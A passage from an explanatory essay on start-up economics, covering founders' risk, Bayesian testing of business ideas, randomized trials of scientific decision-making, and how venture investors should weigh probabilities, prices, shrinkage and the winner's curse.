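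Suppose a founder with $1 million of savings has a 25% chance of making $20 million and otherwise makes nothing. The average gain is $5 million. Her certainty equivalent is $1.1 million at γ = 1 and about $310,000 at γ = 2. If she starts with $5 million instead, her certainty equivalent at γ = 2 rises to $1.25 million, because she would still be comfortable if the venture failed.

Hall and Woodward made this calculation with real payoffs and included the low salaries that founders draw while they wait. The table, from their 2008 working paper, gives the certainty equivalent of founding a venture-backed company, beyond that of a salaried job, in millions of dollars. That paper put the average payoff at $4.4 million, not the later figure of $5.8 million.

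| γ | Salary in the other job | Savings of $1 million | Savings of $5 million | Savings of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | $300,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | $600,000 | −1.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Hall and Woodward treat 2 as the normal value of γ. At that value, a founder who has less than about $700,000 in savings and could earn $300,000 in a job would do better to keep the job. In the published version, the certainty equivalent at γ = 2 is only slightly above zero. These results are for founders whom venture capitalists have already backed, so the prospects are worse for someone who still has to find an investor.

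Tomasik noticed that the published paper describes its headline average of $5.8 million in two ways. The abstract calls it exit cash, but elsewhere it is the advantage over a $300,000 job for someone indifferent to risk. The working paper describes its $4.4 million in the same two ways. Tomasik calculates that the shares alone come to about $6 million, so the confusion makes little difference to anyone's decision.

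The most valuable exits tended to come early, so a company that has gone years without one has poorer prospects than it had at the start. In the working paper's standard case (γ = 2, $1 million of savings and a $300,000 alternative), a founder would gain by leaving in the ninth year. The gain is small, since an extra salary of at most $19,000 a year would keep her at the company.

Founders can't easily sell this risk. Investors hold many companies and could bear it with little difficulty, but they want the founder's income to depend on her company so that she works hard. The risk matters less to someone who will donate the money. Shulman argued that a tenth vaccine protects a tenth child, while a tenth Ferrari does little for its owner, so a donor can treat a one in ten chance of giving $10,000 as about as good as giving $1,000. The engineer in his example might keep the first $10 million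 and give away half of anything above it. Tomasik agrees only in part, because a very large donor runs out of the best causes to fund.

### Choosing a test

A founder can often gather better information herself instead of waiting for a programme's decision, and she can use likelihood ratios to choose which kind to gather.

Suppose a founder gives her product a 20% chance of finding a market. Building it will cost $300,000, and a market would be worth $2 million to her, so her expected gain from building it is $100,000. Before building it, she could ask 20 clinics for a deposit. She thinks there is a 60% chance that at least five will pay if there is a market, and a 10% chance if there isn't.

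Five deposits therefore have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise her probability to 60%. Fewer than five have a ratio of 0.44 and would lower it to 10%. At 60% she expects to gain $900,000 by building the product, and at 10% she expects to lose $100,000, so she would stop. The good result has a 20% chance, which makes the plan with the test worth $180,000. That is $80,000 more than the plan without the test, so the test is well worth running if it takes her a few weeks.

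Asking the clinics whether they like the idea would be cheaper. But if nine in ten would politely say yes whatever the product's prospects, their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the founder's estimate of success. Before running a test, it helps to write down the percentage of clinics expected to say yes if the product has good prospects and the percentage if it doesn't, since a founder who sees three deposits first can easily persuade herself that three was a good result.

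This way of thinking has recently become known as Bayesian entrepreneurship. The textbook *Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (Agrawal, Camuffo and colleagues, 2026) brings together work on how founders form beliefs about an opportunity, test them and choose a strategy. *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (Gans, 2025) describes three pillars of the approach: people hold different beliefs about the same idea, founders start with stronger priors than others do, and everyone updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. The second pillar describes founders' confidence but doesn't show that it is justified.

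One objection to this approach is that nobody knows the probability that an untried idea will work. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, call such probabilities unknowable until someone invests. Gans replies with a formal model in which people have no single probability to work with, and argues that the approach's main predictions about experiments, finance and strategy still hold. For the founder with the clinics, an unknown probability is a reason to run the test. She can also try other priors. With a prior of 10%, she should not build the product untested, but the test still has a positive value because five deposits would raise her probability of success to 40%.

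### Do founders who test their ideas do better?

Arnaldo Camuffo and his colleagues have run randomized trials on how founders make decisions. The first, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), involved 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined it with three more trials, in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

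Every founder in these trials got free training in the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of a business model. Teachers told the treated founders to use the tools to set out a theory of why their business would create value, derive predictions from it, test those and revise their beliefs. The other founders could use the tools as they liked. One treated founder in London, who sold consumer electronics, theorized that customers don't understand technical details and only want their problem solved. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as plain products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

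Treated founders were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project during the study, and they stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier. Across all firms, 34% abandoned their project. The effect on abandonment was positive in all four trials, but in the first it was 3.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Treated founders were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change to their product or customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The first trial found that treated firms made more radical changes overall, but the other three did not replicate this result.

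More quitting is an improvement only if founders quit the right projects. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making as Bayesian Learning* (Novelli, 2026) describes a follow-up by Coali, Gambardella and Novelli that tested whether the training had made founders too critical. If it had, the projects trained founders dropped should have been better than those the other group dropped. But the trained founders' abandoned projects were no more likely to have attracted outside funding, and experts had not rated them more highly at the start. Trained founders also tended to lower their estimates of a project's value before ending it, as people who update on evidence should.

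The gap in quitting did not last. By 2023, up to five years after the training, 75.8% of treated founders and 81.8% of the others had ended their projects, a difference that chance could explain. So the training seems mainly to have led founders to quit sooner, when most would have quit anyway. Among founders who quit, the treated ones went on to start more new projects, an average of 0.8 each compared with 0.5. That fits the idea that quitting early frees people for something better, but nobody has yet shown that the new projects were better.

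The evidence on revenue is weaker. Treated firms earned about €7,000 more on average. Average revenue in the sample was under €16,000, but many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a handful of firms can produce or remove an effect of this size. The estimate was positive in each trial but statistically clear only in Turin, where it was about €3,250.

The benefit may also depend on timing. Novelli reports a study with Chiara Spina in which treated firms at an average stage of development ended the programme with 13% less revenue than the other group, while those well ahead of the average ended with 38% more. Founders still choosing a business model reconsidered the whole plan and delayed selling, whereas those who had settled on one used the tests to improve it. The programme ended too soon to show whether the delay eventually helped the first group. A founder who starts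 testing early should at least keep enough money to last through the months when she is reconsidering her plan.

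## What an investor should do with the revised probability

Unlike a founder, who decides whether to spend years on one venture, an investor can choose among hundreds. But news that makes a venture look better usually also raises its share price, so the venture with the higher chance of success can be the worse investment.

### The break-even probability

Suppose success means a sale for $1 billion and every other outcome pays investors nothing. An investor buys 1% of a start-up at a valuation of $10 million, so she pays $100,000. Later rounds issue new shares, which halve her percentage (investors call this dilution). If the company succeeds, she gets 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million. For the whole company, that is a price of $10 million for a payoff of $500 million, and the size of her stake drops out:

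break-even probability = valuation / payoff on success after dilution

average return = probability of success × payoff on success after dilution / valuation

At $10 million, the break-even probability is 2%. If the chance of success is also 2%, the investor just gets her stake back on average.

Now the start-up raises a Series A at a $50 million valuation. Its chance of success rises to 7.6%, the earlier estimate for start-ups outside Y Combinator that have raised a Series A.

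| | Before the Series A | After the Series A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 2% | 7.6% |
| Valuation | $10 million | $50 million |
| Break-even probability | 2% | 10% |
| Average return per dollar | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The round multiplied the probability by 3.8 and the price by 5. A valuation of $38 million would have matched the increase in probability. An investor gains from waiting for a signal only if it raises the probability by a larger factor than it raises the price.

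The table somewhat understates the later buyer's return, because she faces one fewer round of dilution. If the Series A issued a fifth of the company's shares, her payoff would be $625 million and her average return 0.95. Modest outcomes also matter, because venture funds often buy shares that let them take their original money back first when a company sells for a low price. If a quarter of companies returned exactly the stake, that would add 0.25 to both averages and lower the break-even probability at $50 million from 10% to 7.5%.

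A very large payoff makes the break-even probability tiny. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr and colleagues note that the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and eventually made about 320 times its money. An investor who had known the size of that payoff would have needed only a 0.3% chance of receiving it to break even.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how much extra an investor should pay for a famous name. In the VCBench figures, 3.2% of Y Combinator's companies had a very large outcome, compared with 1.9% of all start-ups in that population. An investor who pays twice the usual price for a Y Combinator company can therefore expect about 16% less per dollar than from an average start-up, assuming that successes in both groups pay the same.

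A fivefold difference in price matters exactly as much as a fivefold difference in the probability of success, and even the choices of leading venture firms only roughly tripled the chance of a very large outcome. Some investors still think price hardly matters. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) quotes Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, who argued that start-up valuations differ by at most a factor of five, while the best investments can return 1,000 times the stake. His advice suits an investor who is sure she has found the next Airbnb and is negotiating terms. An investor comparing companies that each have a 2% to 8% chance has more reason to consider the price, which is one of the few things she knows exactly.

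A high price can also be a good sign, as it was for the companies that the Chicago fund refused as too expensive. Nobody has compared those companies' returns with the prices the fund would have had to pay, so it is unclear whether the refusals were mistakes.

### Paying for evidence in stages

An investor can pay for a test and revise the probability of success before deciding whether to fund a project. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so funding it loses $10 on average. Suppose there is a test that one project in ten passes, and that a project that passes has a 10% chance of working. (The test has a likelihood ratio of 11.) A project that passes has an expected value of $1,000 and costs $110, so funding it gains $890 on average. Since the chance of passing is 10%, the test is worth running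 if it costs less than $89.

The test saves the investor from spending $110 on the nine projects in ten that fail it. It doesn't improve any project, so the overall chance of success is still 1%.

In a larger invented case, the test is the first stage of the work. A company needs $20 million in total and has a 10% chance of being worth $150 million. Funding it all at once loses $5 million on average. But the first $3 million pays for a prototype, which will work for 90% of the companies that would succeed and 20% of those that would not.

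| | Prototype works | Prototype fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 27% | 73% |
| Probability of success afterwards | 33% | 1.4% |
| Expected gain from spending the other $17 million | +$33 million | −$14.9 million |

An investor who stops if the prototype fails has an expected gain of $5.9 million, which is 27% of $33 million, minus the first $3 million. The right to abandon the company is worth $10.9 million, the difference between that gain and the $5 million loss.

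She gets this gain only if she stops when the prototype fails. If founders with failed prototypes persuade her to continue a little more than half the time, the gain disappears. Kerr and colleagues report that large corporations find it hard to end projects, partly because the managers in charge have careers to protect. Venture funds often bring in a new investor at each round, so that someone without a stake in the earlier decision judges the company. Some of the best funds abandon companies at the highest rates.

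Once the prototype works, a fair valuation is $50 million including the new $17 million, which leaves $33 million for the existing shares. Before the prototype, those shares are worth 27% of that, or $8.9 million. An investor who buys her first shares at a higher valuation is overpaying, even if she invests in stages. If she buys more shares at the fair price after the good news, that purchase only breaks even on average. To profit from it, she has to know something that outsiders don't, or have secured the right to buy at a lower price.

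Staging also adds the danger that a company with a working prototype may find nobody lending or investing that year. In the example, the first $3 million is worth spending only if the chance of finding the other $17 million after a good result is above 34%. Kerr and colleagues call this danger financing risk, and they think it is worst for radical technologies that need many rounds of funding. They cite evidence that companies first funded in boom years failed more often, but that the ones that succeeded were worth more when they went public or were sold. This is what one would expect if plentiful funding let investors back riskier ventures.

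Whether an investor can stage an investment depends on how much the early evidence costs. By 2014, industry observers said that an internet company that would have cost $5 million to set up a decade earlier could be set up for less than $50,000. A new way of producing renewable energy may need a full-sized plant before anyone knows whether it works. Drug development is also slow and expensive, but a small company can sell a partly developed drug. In Kerr and colleagues' example, an early experiment raises a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 53, and a pharmaceutical company then buys it.

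Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that learning through a sequence of investments is especially valuable for new ventures, because most fail completely and a few succeed enormously. The returns do look like that. Among American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009, Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and these produced about half of all the gross returns. (Many exits had no recorded value, so the last figure relies on estimates.)

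If investors could recognise that 6% at the start, they would have little need to invest in stages. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The firm had put more than $1 billion into start-ups over a decade. The correlation between score and return was 0.1, and the companies that returned more than three times the investment had received much the same scores as those that lost money. Among start-ups that angel investors had funded, the correlation between initial interest and success was below 0.1.

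These correlations cover only companies that the investors chose to fund, so they don't measure any skill in rejecting the rest. Jang and Kaplan contrast the result with the Chicago fund's success in choosing which companies to analyse and which to back. The two findings are compatible, because an investor may be able to tell a poor company from a promising one but not rank the promising ones. In that case, she should not put far more money into her favourite before new evidence arrives.

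### Giving signals the wrong weight

An investor can also go wrong by giving some signals too much weight and others too little. People usually suspect that investors overrate founders and underrate what the founders are selling.

For each type of score the Chicago fund gave, Jang and Kaplan sorted the companies into fifths. They estimated how much moving up one fifth changed a company's chance of raising various sums, holding its other scores, its industry and the date constant. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

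| Score one fifth higher | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | +4.0 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Market | +0.2 | +3.3 | −0.2 |
| Product | +1.3 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

Of these, only team at $1 million and product at $10 million and $25 million are statistically clear. Jang and Kaplan conclude that a good team gets a company its first funding, but that the business matters more for the larger sums. Raising the larger sums matters most to an investor. At the end of 2022, the fund's median investment in a company that had raised less than $10 million was worth what the fund had paid. The median was 3.0 times the cost for companies that had raised at least $10 million, and 6.4 times for those with at least $25 million.

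The evidence against team scores is weaker than that conclusion suggests. For raising $10 million, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +4 points for the team score and from +1 to +6 for the product score, so the two could easily have the same effect. Without the adjustments, both scores have a correlation of about 0.15 with raising $10 million. The contrast is sharper at $25 million, but only about 25 of the 361 companies raised that much. It also isn't clear that this fund overrated teams, because Jang and Kaplan estimate that, after allowing for industry and date, the product score influenced its decisions more than the team score did.

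Jang and Kaplan's most useful result for an investor may be that companies scoring in the top two fifths for both product and market were 22 to 28 percentage points more likely than other scored companies to raise $10 million. They also did so slightly more often than the companies the fund chose. Requiring a strong team as well made almost no difference. However, Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations on the same 361 companies, so an investor should test this rule on new companies before using it.

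*Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports a randomised experiment with the emails that AngelList sends to investors about start-ups raising money. The experiment randomly varied whether each investor saw details of the founding team, the company's traction (its sales or number of users), and its current investors. The average investor responded strongly to information about the team, but not to traction or to the names of existing lead investors. The lack of response to existing investors is some evidence against the cascade model in this setting, at least when investors are reading an email.

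Bernstein and colleagues, including Laws, who was AngelList's chief operating officer, argue that investing on information about the team is rational. This need not conflict with Jang and Kaplan, because the two studies measured different things. The experiment shows what catches investors' attention, and the Chicago scores show what was associated with later funding. An investor is right to become more interested when she reads about a strong team if the likelihood ratio is above 1. She overrates the team if she reacts as though the ratio were 4 when it is 1.5.

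Two studies have used machine learning to look for such errors. In one, the behavioural economist Diag Davenport trained an algorithm to predict the performance of 16,054 companies that had gone through leading incubators and accelerators between 2009 and 2016 (Chicago Booth Review, *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, 2022). Davenport found that about half of the investments in these companies were "predictably bad". Putting that money into stocks or bonds instead would have gained investors over $900 million on investments of $9 billion. Investors had relied too much on founders' backgrounds, such as where they had studied, especially when the company was weak.

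In the paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), a "predictably bad" investment is one whose predicted return was below that of readily available alternatives. The start-up with a 7.6% chance of success and a $50 million valuation would qualify, even though it could still succeed.

Davenport says the predictions used only what investors could have known at the time. Jang and Kaplan object that the data came from PitchBook, which shows a company's record as it stands now. The algorithm may therefore have used later information, which would make it look more accurate, and the investors more careless, than they were.

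Lyonnet and Stern avoid much of this problem by using a French government survey of new businesses, linked to their later tax records. They trained a model on 84,583 companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on 37,353 founded in 2010. The model and the investors often agreed. The median venture-backed company had a higher predicted chance of being sold or listed than 83% of all companies. But investors also backed companies with poor predictions and missed others with excellent ones. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of the backed companies that the model ranked lowest would have raised the average return multiple by 40%.

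The study also found that investors favoured some founders more than the predictions justified, by a factor of 1.4 for men, two for founders based in Paris, and three for graduates of elite schools. All three groups did succeed more often than average, but investors overestimated their advantage.

Lyonnet and Stern's explanation is close to the inversion mistake. Elite graduates made up 6% of founders in the survey. If they ran 18% of the most successful companies, an elite education would triple a founder's chance of great success, say from 0.5% to 1.5%. An investor who thinks of famous founders will remember many elite graduates and may conclude that elite graduates usually succeed. She will also forget that other founders ran 82% of the most successful companies.

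Jang and Kaplan object that this study does not identify the companies investors actually considered, so it could count a profitable plumbing firm that never wanted venture capital as a missed opportunity. Lyonnet and Stern accept that their data do not show who sought funding. But when they considered only companies in the same industries and places as those with venture backing, choosing the companies with the best predictions would still have raised returns by about 50%. The model could also distinguish good companies from bad among those that had venture backing, all of which had wanted it.

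This is a fairly good answer, but it leaves out the price of the shares. The model predicts revenue, and Lyonnet and Stern acknowledge that using revenue to measure returns assumes that every founder gets the same deal terms. If founders whom investors overlook would sell shares for less, the missed profit is larger than the estimate. If other funds used the same model, they would bid up those prices and the profit would shrink. Bissoto (2024), another machine-learning study of venture capital, finds evidence that some investors already use such tools and suggests that this may have made outcomes harder to predict in recent years.

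### The winner's curse

An investor whose estimates are right on average will still tend to overpay when she competes with others. Suppose five investors estimate the value of a company worth $10 million, and their errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of $4.2 million. The highest estimate will average $14.9 million. With ten investors, it will average $16.4 million. If everyone bids her estimate, the winner is usually the one who overestimated the company's value most, which economists call the winner's curse. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, she tends to overpay by less, but with five bidders that price still averages $12.1 million.

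To correct such estimates, an investor needs to know how noisy they are. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, collected scores from 67 competitions in which judges graded 2,650 start-ups. Differences between judges grading the same start-up accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Each start-up's average score also contains some noise. After correcting for this, only about 30% of the variation in a single judge's scores reflects differences between start-ups.

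An investor whose estimates are this noisy should pull them most of the way back towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

Here w is 0.3. Suppose that companies of a certain kind have a 2% chance of success on average and pay $500 million if they succeed, so the average one is worth $10 million. An investor puts one company's chance at 3.2%, which would make it worth $16 million. Her corrected estimate is 2% + 0.3 × (3.2% − 2%) = 2.36%, which makes it worth $11.8 million.

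Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is the same compromise as the one between a narrow and a broad reference class. An estimate based on an impression or a score needs shrinking, unlike a posterior calculated with Bayes' theorem. The better the estimate, the less shrinking it needs. At the venture firm whose scores had a correlation of 0.1 with returns, the predicted return for a company that scored one standard deviation above the firm's average should have been only a tenth of a standard deviation above average.

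Shrinkage is enough for an investor who picks her favourite from a list that nobody else is bidding on. If she has outbid four rivals with equally noisy estimates, she has also learned that all four valued the company less than she did. Correcting for this lowers her estimate further, to about 2.1%, or $10.7 million. She has to make this correction before she bids.

Bidders who know all this bid cautiously, so the owner of an excellent business may be offered a price that makes sense for an average one and refuse it. The businesses that remain for sale are then worse than average. *Essays on Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (Gius, 2025, an MIT dissertation) found signs of this in auctions of digital businesses, where buyers' lack of information severely depressed bids and kept valuable start-ups from being sold. A founder with good evidence can reduce the problem by letting buyers check it.

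### When evaluators disagree

So far we have treated a rival's lower estimate as evidence that an investor's own estimate is too high. This is right if the two disagree because they have seen different evidence or made different mistakes, but it can be wrong if they started from different priors.

Fred Wilson, a venture capitalist, declined to invest in Airbnb because he could not picture air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel room, while Paul Graham was enthusiastic. Suppose that before meeting the founders, one investor gives a company like this a 0.5% chance of success and another gives it 4%. They then see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5, and both correctly update, the first to 2.5% and the second to 17%. At a valuation of $20 million and a payoff of $500 million, the break-even probability is 4%, so the first refuses and the second invests.

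A third investor who hears of the refusal should ask what would have changed the first investor's mind. If she would have turned down any company that rents out strangers' homes, her refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about this one. But the third investor shouldn't dismiss every such refusal, because an investor's low prior may come from watching ten similar companies fail.

Gius tested whether disagreement between judges is itself a good sign. Among start-ups with the same average score, those with 20% more disagreement later raised about a third more money. They were also more likely to have revenue of at least $1 million and no more likely to close, so disagreement was not just a mark of a risky business. The proposed reason is that an idea that divides experts attracts fewer imitators than one everyone likes, so its founder has fewer competitors. Such an idea may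 also be cheaper to invest in, since fewer people are bidding.

The extra funding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a start-up needs only one keen investor to raise money, and for a given average score, more disagreement means that its keenest supporter is keener. This is the winner's curse again, seen from the founder's side. The results for revenue and the chance of a sale or listing are more persuasive, but they held only for the half of start-ups whose written descriptions least resembled the others. Among more conventional ideas, disagreement predicted more funding but not more success, so the disagreement about them was probably mostly noise. About half of the sample came from one competition in Arizona, and the chance of a sale or listing was PitchBook's forecast for companies that had not yet been sold or listed.

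The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on the idea. If judges give a familiar product scores of 2 and 6, an investor can sensibly use the average, but if the product is very unusual, she should first find out why they disagree. The judges in these competitions disagreed least about teams and most about business models, and those who had founded companies differed most from the other judges. A fund that requires all its partners to agree will tend to choose impressive founders with familiar plans.

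Unusual ideas can also become too expensive once there is evidence that they work. In *Commercializing Contrarian Ideas*, Gius studied hundreds of contests between AI methods, some mainstream and some that most researchers had dismissed. Researchers who won with an unpopular method, even narrowly, were much more likely to found a start-up than close runners-up. A narrow win is weak evidence of quality, so the difference suggests that investors had backed too few unpopular methods before the contests and then rushed to fund the winners.

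An investor who had looked at the runners-up might have done better. Suppose the winner and a runner-up each had a 2% chance of success and a $10 million valuation before the contest. The win brings in money and staff, which raises the winner's chance to 6%, but investors bid its valuation up to $50 million. If success pays $500 million, the winner returns 0.6 times the stake on average, while the runner-up returns 1.0 times. The attention going to the winner may hurt the runner-up, but the runner-up's chance of success would have to fall below 1.2% before it became the worse investment.
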